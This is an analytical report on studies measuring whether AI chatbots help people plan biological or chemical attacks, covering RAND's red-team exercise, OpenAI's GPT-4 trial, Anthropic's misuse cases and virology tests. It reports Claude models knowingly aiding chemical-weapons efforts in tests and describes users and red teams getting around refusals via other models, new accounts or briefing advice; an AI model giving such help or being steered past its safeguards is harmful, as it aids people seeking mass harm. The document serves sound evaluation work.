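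In 2026 Anthropic used two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and judged that it posed no more chemical or biological risk than the earlier Claude Mythos 5. A risk report Anthropic published early that year has a chapter on novel weapons, which covers how people use the models, the company's precautions and its overall assessment.

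Anthropic had also begun to report on chemical weapons, although it had run no tests of its own for them when it released Opus 4. In February 2026 it said that two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in some tests where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The models' safeguards failed because they gave help they should have refused, but this is little evidence of whether the help would have been useful.

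### The accounts Anthropic banned

All of this evidence came from tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which real users used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

The first case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator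 returned within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with write-ups of the research.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal influenza virus adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that they had provided mainly clerical help. In the third, a customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on a family of poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the project concerned weakening a virus. The last two cases involved computer-aided toxin design in state-supported research programmes, largely for stated medical purposes. Claude helped with most of this work because the filters were meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

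Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company withheld the names of people, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure what the researchers were trying to do. The headline implies more than Anthropic claimed. The same research could lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus, and it is seldom possible to tell from chat logs which one a scientist intends. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use by what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

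The cases are good evidence that professional scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude want it enough to get around the restrictions. Nobody knows how these researchers would have done without Claude, so the cases are poor evidence of uplift. The researchers also had training, colleagues and in some cases high-security laboratories, whereas most of the argument over open weights is about people acting alone. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so they don't show how common such use is.

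Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. A developer that publishes its weights cannot run such a programme. The conclusion may be correct, but it also suits a company that sells access to closed models, and the five cases are not conclusive. The filters pushed one researcher towards weaker models, but they also pushed requests towards other companies. A refusal from Claude provides no protection if a competitor's model will answer the same request.

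### The forecast three years later

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The forecast applied only if guardrails were missing, and the leading companies added them, so the absence of an AI-assisted attack does not refute it. The fair way to test the forecast is to look at what models could do with their guardrails off.

He was right about the direction on that test. In 2023 Anthropic described the effect as small. In 2025 its own trial found that people with an unrestricted model scored 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, and that each new model had done better than the last. The company then treated its July 2026 model as able to help with known weapons. In September it wrote that it could no longer say, as it had of older models, that its models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user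 with dangerous research.

The stronger part of the forecast, that models would fill in all the missing pieces, remains unproven. Shortly before the period began, every participant in the Opus 4 trial still made critical errors. The 2026 ratings suggest that later models do better, but they are cautious classifications by the company that made the forecast, and they do not show that a novice can complete every step. Written plans could not show this either, because some of the missing pieces are laboratory skills. Amodei also predicted only a "substantial risk", which is compatible with almost any outcome.

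### What closed models can show about open ones

All the models in these reports are closed. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it suspected malicious people could adapt openly available models to extract harmful biological knowledge if developers released sufficiently capable ones. Amodei gave the Senate a similar warning. Neither reported a test of an open model.

The Opus 4 trial comes closest to testing an open-weight model, because its participants used a version without safeguards, much as an attacker could with downloaded weights. Its result would carry over to an open-weight model that matched Opus 4's knowledge of biology and that people could alter without damaging its abilities. General progress in open models will probably produce such a model eventually, and other researchers have measured how soon. But a model can match Opus 4 at programming or mathematics and still have less knowledge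 of virology, particularly if its developer left dangerous papers out of the training data.

The evidence from the banned accounts is harder to apply to open-weight models. Anthropic found the accounts because their requests passed through its servers. If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no logs to examine. The lack of similar reports about open-weight models is therefore no evidence of how people use them.

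## RAND's red-team comparison of attack plans

In the summer of 2023, RAND ran an exercise that included an internet-only group, which both MIT exercises had lacked. An interim report in October described the method, and RAND published the results on 25 January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, reported that teams with a chatbot wrote slightly worse attack plans, on average, than teams with only the internet, though chance could easily explain the difference.

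### Four scenarios and 12 main teams

Each team played a group planning a biological attack. The researchers wrote four scenarios: a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group seeking attention for its cause, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies, and a private military company preparing the ground for an adversary's conventional campaign. Each scenario specified the group's aims and resources, and the place and people it would attack.

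Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. In total, four teams had only the internet and eight also had a chatbot. RAND assigned the teams at random.

Each team had three members, who could each work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. That allowed up to 240 hours per plan, whereas the groups in the MIT classroom had one hour with a shared computer. Ideally, a team included a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models well. All participants were researchers at RAND or at Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had tested Claude for Anthropic. They could use only English-language sources, and no printed material or dark web sites. Their briefing packs included two pages on working with a chatbot, with advice on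 getting past refusals.

The main teams were therefore more like a small organised group with some training than the lone novice at issue in most of the argument over open weights. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) also pointed out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that no team had a chatbot without the internet. This gap matters less, because a real attacker would have both.

### How the judges scored a plan

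Each team wrote one plan. Eight experts judged the plans, four for biology and four for operations, meaning every part of an attack other than the science. Two of the eight worked at RAND and two at Gryphon. The experts scored each plan from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Scores from 1 to 3 counted as "untenable", 4 to 6 as "problematic" and 7 to 9 as "satisfactory".

The experts scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest score explained it first, followed by the expert who gave the highest, and the others added anything those two had missed. Everyone then gave a final score. Mouton and colleagues do not say whether the experts knew which teams had used a chatbot. If the experts knew, their expectations about chatbots could have influenced the scores.

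The researchers calculated each plan's viability as the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. In the third scenario, for example, the team with LLM A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, giving a viability of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88. The geometric mean penalises lopsided plans, since an attack whose biology does not work will fail however good its logistics are. The researchers considered a plan that scored 3 on both counts more worrying than one that scored 5 and 1.

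This makes sense for the same reason that the chances of success at each stage of an attack multiply. But the scores are not probabilities, so a plan that scores 4 is not necessarily twice as likely to succeed as one that scores 2.

### The results

The viability scores of the 12 main teams were as follows.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doomsday cult | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
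| 2. Domestic terrorist group | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3. Terrorist faction | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4. Private military company | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 below the internet-only teams. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide in about 64% of such trials.

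Taken separately, neither chatbot made a statistically significant difference. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 lower (p = 0.25). LLM A's teams scored higher than the internet-only teams in two scenarios and lower in the other two.

On the separate score for biology, the teams with each chatbot did worse than the internet-only team in three of the four scenarios. On the score for operations, the teams with LLM A averaged 3.94, against 3.06 for the internet-only teams, and never scored below the internet-only team. That was the most favourable result for either chatbot, but its p-value was 0.14, and one of four such comparisons can be expected to look fairly good by chance.

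There were only four internet-only teams, so one unusual team could shift the result considerably. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise, and the researchers suspected it had underperformed. Without that scenario, the chatbot teams would have trailed by 0.57 instead of 0.22.

None of the 12 plans reached the satisfactory range. The best scored 5.11, on a scale where 5 means several modest flaws. Mouton and colleagues gave three possible reasons why chatbots had made no measurable difference. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the exercise may have prevented anyone from developing a realistic plan, or planning such an attack may be very hard. They acknowledged that either of the first two could produce a null result even if chatbots were dangerous.

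They supported the third by citing a database that recorded 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons out of 209,706 attacks in about 50 years. The 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each. The report gives their share of all attacks as 0.0001%, but it is about 0.02%. The record shows that such attacks are rare and usually fail. It doesn't show which obstacle stopped the people who tried, so we can't tell from it whether a chatbot would remove that obstacle.

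### The benefit the study could have missed

Peppin and colleagues list the study's sample size as 45, the number of participants. The relevant number for the main comparison is 12, the number of teams, because each team produced one plan.

Mouton and colleagues did not publish a confidence interval, but a rough one can be calculated from their figures. They reported a t-value of -0.49, which is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance if the trial were repeated. Dividing the difference, -0.22, by -0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45. With so few teams, a 95% interval extends about two and a quarter standard errors in each direction, from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. Comparing teams only within the same scenario, to allow for differences in difficulty, gives a slightly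 wider range.

A benefit of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan's score from 3.52 to 4.32, the score of the best internet-only team. In a later trial, researchers at Amazon required an improvement of at least a tenth of a scale's range to call uplift material. RAND's scale spans eight points, so the same threshold would be 0.8. The exercise therefore could not quite rule out a benefit large enough to meet that threshold.

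The RAND study did rule out a very large effect. If the chatbots of 2023 had turned poor plans into satisfactory ones, the average score would have risen by about three and a half points, and the study would almost certainly have detected that rise even with only 12 teams. The 38-point gap that Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, on a scale from 0 to 100%, would be about three points on RAND's scale, if the two scales are comparable at all.

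The interval for LLM A alone is much wider, from about 1.8 points worse to 2 points better, because it is based on comparing four teams with four others. It therefore provides very little evidence about whether the better of the two chatbots helped.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small and wrote that it could have detected a change of about 1.0 in the viability score. That is roughly the smallest gap between the averages that would have been statistically significant, so the study would have missed a true benefit of one point about half the time. The true benefit would have had to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

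The researchers also thought that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. This looks too low, because halving the detectable difference takes four times as many teams. Going from 1.0 to 0.22 would therefore take about 20 times as many, or 240 teams. Nobody needs to detect a difference that small, though. A study that could reliably find a benefit of 0.8 would need about three times as many teams as RAND had, which would be expensive but possible.

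McCaslin and colleagues later recommended that reports of small uplift studies be clear about what the studies have the statistical power to show. RAND's report does this in its conclusions, but its key findings list the null result without the power figure.

### Larger and smaller trials since

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a larger trial at Amazon, in which 527 people with limited technical training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Of these, 139 worked on biology, in three groups of 45 to 49. One group had a model from the start, one had only a search engine, and one wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. The experts who scored the plans did not know who had used the model, and staff had removed remarks that might reveal this.

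The trial found no material uplift in biology. This null result is more informative than RAND's, partly because the trial was larger and partly because the same method detected uplift for radiological weapons. RAND had no comparable check that its scoring could detect help from a chatbot. However, Amazon was testing its own model, and it set a demanding standard by requiring the model to improve both new and existing plans. Participants also had only six hours to write a new plan, compared with seven weeks in RAND's study.

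Some developers still draw too much from small trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus, ten using Beam, a new model, and ten using Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The developer noted that the study was not statistically significant and then concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. But the trial compared the models only with each other, so it did not measure uplift over the internet. The zeros are somewhat reassuring, but if 30% of novices could score above zero with Beam, a group of ten would still include at most one such novice about 15% of the time.

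Laboratory work is even harder to study at this scale. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest trial of its type but describes it as underpowered.

### Team composition and the three extra teams

Mouton and colleagues thought who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a chatbot. Scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11 among the chatbot teams and from 2.99 to 4.32 among the internet-only teams, partly because some scenarios were harder than others. Members also differed in their knowledge of dangerous biological research and the time they gave to the exercise.

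This is partly a finding and partly a weakness in the method, because differences between teams that are unrelated to the chatbot make its effect harder to see. The researchers proposed using more teams, matching their skills more closely and giving every team the same background information at the start.

Three extra teams worked on the third scenario, all with a chatbot. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The team using LLM A scored 2.12 for viability. The report gives 1.25 for the team using LLM B, but this appears to be an error, because 1.25 was that team's operational score. Combining it with the team's biological score of 3.00 gives a viability score of 1.94. Either way, the LLM B team ranked last of the 15 teams and the LLM A team third from last.

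These teams were the closest RAND came to testing beginners. Their low scores suggest that in 2023 a chatbot did not make up for a lack of biology knowledge. But RAND had no internet-only team of the same kind, so these teams might have done even worse without a chatbot, as Mouton and colleagues acknowledged.

The third extra team, which used LLM B, scored highest of all, at 5.24. RAND added it after noticing that other teams were struggling to get useful answers. Its members were experts at using language models, including getting past refusals, but had no background in biology or operations. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this score was nearly double the average of the two main chatbot teams in the same scenario.

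This may be evidence that a chatbot is dangerous in skilled hands, though the team started and finished later than the others and its plan was scored differently. Only four experts scored it, and they did not hold the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off leaves about 4.7, which would still be the second-best score of the 15, so easier scoring alone does not account for the result.

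The researchers read the team's chat logs and talked to its members. They concluded that the biology in its plan came from careful reading of academic papers, and that the main tactics did not come from the chatbot either. If that is right, the result supports 1a3orn's argument about substitution, since the published literature was the more useful source. It would also mean, worryingly, that people without training in biology can make substantial progress on an attack plan using the literature. The score of one team, with no matching internet-only team, cannot show how much the chatbot contributed, so the logs are better evidence on that question.

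*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* takes this preference for description much further, arguing that researchers should give up on statistical power in uplift studies and describe how AI changes what people do. The logs and interviews from RAND's exercise do explain far more than the averages, but relying on description is risky because participants can be poor judges of their own work. In the first scenario, the team with LLM B said it had got the information it needed, but its plan received the lowest score of the 12 main teams.

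### Refusals and altered models

LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. One team said LLM A saved time but offered nothing beyond the literature, and another found it hard to use even as a research assistant. LLM B discussed an attack more readily, but its answers came in small pieces and contained mistakes. Users spent time checking them, and one team thought the model might have slowed it down.

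LLM A's results therefore reflect its safeguards as well as its knowledge. That is the right thing to measure for a hosted model, but the exercise cannot show how useful LLM A would have been without its refusals. The null result is therefore weak evidence about altered open-weight models, such as the version of Llama 2 used in the MIT hackathon. Mouton and colleagues said they had not examined fine-tuned models or models without safeguards. They thought such models might be less capable at the time, but that later ones could be both more capable and less restricted. RAND examined that question in a 2026 study.

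Refusals alone do not explain the teams' scores, because LLM B refused less than LLM A and its teams scored lower. Like the altered Llama 2, LLM B made mistakes that removing its safeguards would not have fixed. But such mistakes could not be expected to remain an obstacle, since developers were working hard to make models more accurate for ordinary customers.

It isn't clear whether either chatbot was an open-weight model, because RAND withheld their names to keep readers from drawing conclusions about particular products. Walsh objected that naming them would have let researchers compare results across models. The omission has also led to mistakes. The paper on Amazon's trial says that RAND tested GPT-4, but RAND's report does not say so.

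Meta later ran a similar test on a model that was certainly open. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes teams of two who had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack, using either the internet alone or both the internet and Llama 3. Meta gave the model web search and tools for running code, and calculated beforehand how many teams it needed. It found no significant uplift. This result is more relevant to open weights than RAND's, but Meta was deciding whether to release its own model, and an attacker could train the released weights further.

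### What a null result on planning means

The exercise tested only planning. Mouton and colleagues borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had said that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. They expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning. That greater difficulty is usually a reason to worry less about chatbots, but it also makes a null result less reassuring, because a planning exercise will not detect help with troubleshooting in the laboratory.

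The researchers also read every conversation with the chatbots. They called some answers "unfortunate", on subjects such as choosing, producing and delivering an agent. They considered none harmful, by which they meant able to substantially increase the danger a malicious person poses. They thought the unfortunate answers mostly repeated what was already on the internet.

That judgement has the same hindsight problem as 1a3orn's Google searches. RAND had better support for it, though, because four teams had worked with the internet alone and had done about as well as the others.

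Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. A null result from 12 teams cannot establish this. The low scores and the chat logs are better evidence, but the internet-only teams also scored low, which suggests the task was hard for everyone. A chatbot can still help people with a task that neither they nor it can finish. In a more careful passage, the researchers wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk."

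RAND was less careful in its publicity. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter sent on the day of publication, told readers that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". Walsh thought RAND may have overstated its results by saying that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because RAND had studied only people's ability to write a plan. The exercise supports the narrower claim that two unnamed chatbots from 2023, with their safeguards on, did not greatly improve the plans of small teams of researchers.

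Other RAND authors soon concluded that newer models do increase the risk. For *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024, one of them open-weight. They showed that the models could give accurate guidance, which the chatbots in RAND's red-team study had often failed to do, but questioning a model does not measure uplift.

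## OpenAI's randomised test of GPT-4

On 31 January 2024, six days after RAND reported that chatbots had made no measurable difference to its teams' attack plans, OpenAI published a larger trial. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes how 100 people answered questions about making a biological weapon, half using only the internet and half also using GPT-4. People with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average. OpenAI said the difference was not statistically significant, and critics replied that it had used the wrong statistical test.

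### The tasks and the marking

Fifty of the participants were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience. The other 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly gave half of each cohort access to GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. The experts with access used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students with access used the ordinary version with safeguards, because OpenAI allowed only the vetted experts to use the research version.

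Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had also worked with Anthropic and RAND, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of an attack: forming the idea, acquiring materials, producing the agent in quantity, preparing it for use and releasing it. Each task concerned a different process and agent, so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon from start to finish. Participants did all five tasks in random order during a supervised session of up to five hours. They all had some training in using language models, but those in the internet-only groups risked disqualification if they used one.

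A virologist from Gryphon marked each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy meant including all the key steps, completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out, and innovation meant finding new approaches. A second outside expert confirmed the marks, and OpenAI also checked them with a model. The human markers did not see which participants had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they had found it.

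In the scoring for accuracy, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it, since a real attempt would fail at the same point. But Walsh pointed out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule could hide help that GPT-4 gave with later steps.

### The average differences

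With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness. Students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. OpenAI reported these differences without confidence intervals.

The completeness result is harder to interpret because language models write long answers. Someone searching the web may find a detail they consider important but not write it down. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 might have led people to record more rather than find out more.

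OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, which it treated as a threshold for concern. More people reached that threshold with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

GPT-4 did not make people more innovative or save them time, and those who used it did not rate the tasks as easier. An argument in the MIT hackathon paper was that chatbots matter because they make a project seem easy and feasible. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4, which the hackathon had not done, and found no such effect. However, the participants were in an organised study and nearly all finished, so the trial could not show whether a chatbot stops people from giving up.

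The trial can't show that GPT-4 helps experts more than students, because the experts also had a different model. Students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around the safeguards, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a later test with a better design, in which OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary model or an unrestricted one.

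The experts' result is more relevant to open weights because their version of GPT-4 behaved much like a downloaded model with its safeguards removed. OpenAI did not test students with an unrestricted model. It later ran separate tests on an open-weight model of its own.

### Correcting for multiple comparisons

Even if GPT-4 made no difference, a single test would have a 5% chance of producing a significant result. OpenAI made 50 comparisons between the groups, covering five measures for each of five tasks in two cohorts. Chance alone would be expected to produce two or three significant results, and a researcher who reported only those could make a model that gave no help appear dangerous.

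OpenAI guarded against this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.1%. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), a study unrelated to biosecurity, used the same correction, which lowered its threshold to about 0.4%. As a result, a comparison with a p-value of 0.042 did not count as significant, although it would have at the 5% threshold.

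The correction makes real effects harder to detect. If an uncorrected test with 25 people in each group had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of GPT-4, the same test with a threshold of 0.1% would have only about a 25% chance. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, it would not have needed to correct for multiple comparisons, and the difference would have been statistically significant. OpenAI didn't specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both. It probably applied to the experts, whose difference was more than three times as large as the students'. Walsh later wrote that the results as a whole would have been significant without the correction, but the footnote supports this only for total accuracy.

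The result in the footnote also appears to come from a one-sided test, which can show whether GPT-4 improved people's performance but not whether it worsened it. A more conventional two-sided test would require a difference about a fifth larger, and without a p-value in the footnote, readers can't tell whether the result would have passed.

If the experts' difference of 0.88 points passed a one-sided test with 25 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval must lie between about 0.2 points worse with GPT-4 and 1.9 points better. That is compatible with RAND's null result, although the two studies used different scales. A benefit of half a point, for example, would fit both.

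Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. In his view, the correction is meant for studies in which a scientist tries many unrelated comparisons and reports whichever one works. He argued that OpenAI needed only one test because it had one obvious question from the start, which was whether a language model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had done the opposite of p-hacking, which is running many tests until a weak result looks significant. In his view, OpenAI had applied a needless correction, probably by accident, and made a real result look insignificant.

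Marcus supported this by pointing out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. If each task were a coin toss, he wrote, that would happen only one time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better researchers, it would tend to be ahead on every one. In the extreme case, where a person's score on one task completely determined their scores on the others, the GPT-4 group would come out ahead on all five half the time by chance.

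Marcus also noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10 on the task about preparing an agent for use, compared with one of the 25 who had only the internet. He described the experts with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed, but OpenAI counted only a score of 10 as success. If chance alone had divided the five high scorers between the two groups, the internet-only group would have had one or none about 17% of the time. Marcus also picked this task after seeing the results, which is the practice the correction is meant to discourage.

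The case for the correction is strongest for claims like this about a single stage. The correction can also be justified for total accuracy, because OpenAI described five measures without naming one as the main test. If total accuracy had shown no effect and total completeness had shown an impressive one, critics could have made the same complaint about completeness. Marcus seems to have recognised the importance of choosing the test before seeing the results, since he called for a larger study of experts with a single test registered in advance.

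*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* shows how a developer can settle such questions beforehand. In Amazon's trial, an improvement on any one of many measures could count as material uplift, so a false alarm would have been likely without a correction. The researchers specified a decision rule that included a Bonferroni correction and a minimum effect size.

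Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, came closer to Marcus's view. They argued that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and that strict corrections "can hide real risks". They recommended publishing confidence intervals, along with p-values with and without the correction. They also said that researchers who want to claim that a model is safe should set a limit on acceptable uplift and test whether the true effect falls within it.

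OpenAI had warned that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, whereas in a safety test a false negative may be much worse. It wanted the trial to serve as a "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing. An uncorrected test makes sense for that purpose, and for the precautionary rating OpenAI later gave ChatGPT agent, because a false alarm in those cases does little harm. It would do much more harm if it led to a ban on releasing a model.

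Marcus was right about the main question, because accuracy was the natural measure of whether GPT-4 helped. OpenAI should have reported the test of total accuracy, with its p-value, in the main text. That test gives some evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 helped experts write better answers. It doesn't show that the help was large, and it gives little evidence about any particular stage of an attack.

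### "At most a mild uplift"

OpenAI summarised the trial as showing that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The trial did not establish an upper limit as low as that phrase suggests, because the experts' true benefit could have been as much as twice the 0.88 points OpenAI observed.

OpenAI also had no standard for what counted as mild, and said it was unsure how meaningful the increases were. The experts' improvement in accuracy fell just short of Amazon's later threshold for material uplift, which would be 0.9 points on this test. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that people with GPT-4 did 1.15 times as well as people without it. Anthropic later reported a much higher ratio, 2.53, for Claude Opus 4, but the two tests used different tasks and marking schemes.

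The press drew opposite conclusions from the trial, as in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* and DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024). Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the result "good news, sort of". *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item, described the added risk as "negligible", which a trial of this size could not establish.

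People on both sides of the dispute over open weights could quote OpenAI accurately. Opponents of restrictions could cite the lack of a significant difference and OpenAI's remark that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Supporters could cite its interpretation that the research version "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", and its warning that future systems might give malicious people sizeable benefits. Neither use is misleading if the reader also learns how small the groups were.

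Some later accounts misdescribe OpenAI's study. For example, the paper on Amazon's trial lists it among evaluations that had no control groups or randomisation, although OpenAI's study had both.

### Written answers and laboratory work

The trial measured access to information. Participants spent 20 to 30 minutes on a typical task and submitted a written answer. They did not have to obtain materials, use equipment or work out why an experiment had failed.

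OpenAI designed the completeness score to capture the tacit information a person would need to carry out the key steps. But a written answer can show only part of this information. An expert may leave out a precaution that has become habit. A beginner who copies that precaution from GPT-4 would then score higher than the expert, despite being unable to follow it and less capable in a laboratory.

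*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* uses the term "real uplift" only when AI raises an untrained person's practical skills enough to perform a complex technical task competently. OpenAI's trial could not detect that kind of uplift. Many of the specialists McCaslin and colleagues interviewed for their reporting standard doubted that paper-only tasks were a good substitute for real threats.

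Like RAND's exercise, the trial would have missed any help with laboratory troubleshooting. The model could not browse the web or run code, and a few people who had access to it never used it.

OpenAI thought the main obstacles to bioterrorism were probably laboratory access and practical expertise rather than information, because detailed material was already easy to find online and yet attacks had remained rare. This is close to 1a3orn's argument about bottlenecks, and OpenAI's view deserves some weight because the company had just watched 50 people search the internet for such material. But few people have tried to commit such attacks, and a lack of motive would also explain why they are rare.

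### OpenAI's interests

OpenAI was testing a product it already sold, so a finding that GPT-4 was dangerous would have hurt its business. Walsh warned that a perceived conflict of interest would remain whenever AI companies paid for studies meant to inform regulation. McCaslin and colleagues cited Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's flawed research as examples of what can happen when companies supply the evidence that their own products are safe.

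But OpenAI also had reasons to emphasise the danger. A threat from future models would justify the work of its new Preparedness team, which was advertising jobs on the same web page. It would also make those models sound powerful and support the case for keeping weights private, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Critics who assume that a company always plays down risk will therefore sometimes be wrong.

In the trial, OpenAI used a correction that made uplift harder to find, but also a one-sided test and an unrestricted model, which made it easier. Critics found their best argument in the footnote.

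Gryphon's involvement provided a limited outside check. It wrote the tasks, ran the training and supplied the first marker, and its managing director, Casagrande, co-wrote the study. A fully independent group would have had less reason to please OpenAI, but as Walsh noted, non-profits and universities do not automatically get access to unreleased or modified models.

Publishing the data was a stronger safeguard, because anyone who distrusts the correction can run the analysis without it. Vaccaro and colleagues listed nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks, and marked only OpenAI's data as available.

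## Laboratory trials and virology tests since 2025

The studies of 2023 and 2024 scored what people wrote or what chatbots told them, and nobody carried out an experiment. Since 2025 researchers have tried to measure practical laboratory knowledge through question tests and laboratory work. On the question tests, AI models now outscore virologists, and beginners who use the models do far better than beginners with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, beginners with much the same models completed the main tasks no more often than beginners without them.

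### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where Esvelt worked, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. By then models had long been getting near-perfect scores on textbook biology tests, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, so SecureBio designed a test of hands-on knowledge. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279, of which 172 require interpreting an image.

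Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and a person or model has to identify every true one. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

About three dozen virologists answered the test questions that fell within their own areas of expertise. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They averaged about 22%. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. Hindustan Times reported that the latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61%.

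The virologists' average is low partly because of all-or-nothing marking, which magnifies small differences in knowledge. If mistakes are independent, someone who judges each statement in a five-statement question correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, like the average virologist. Someone who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time will get about 44%, like o3. The model may therefore have been only modestly better at judging individual statements, even though its score was twice as high. The strict marking is still defensible, since one wrong decision can ruin an experiment.

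The test also leaves out some of the hardest work. A beginner at a laboratory bench would have to notice the problem, pick out the relevant details and describe them in technical language before a chatbot could help, but the test questions already include all of this. Developers have nonetheless relied on such scores when rating their models' risks.

### Ten beginners and a choice of models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at SecureBio and the American firm Scale AI, tested whether beginners could use the models' knowledge. Participants worked "in silico", meaning on a computer, and did no laboratory work. The researchers used eight sets of tasks, including 60 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test.

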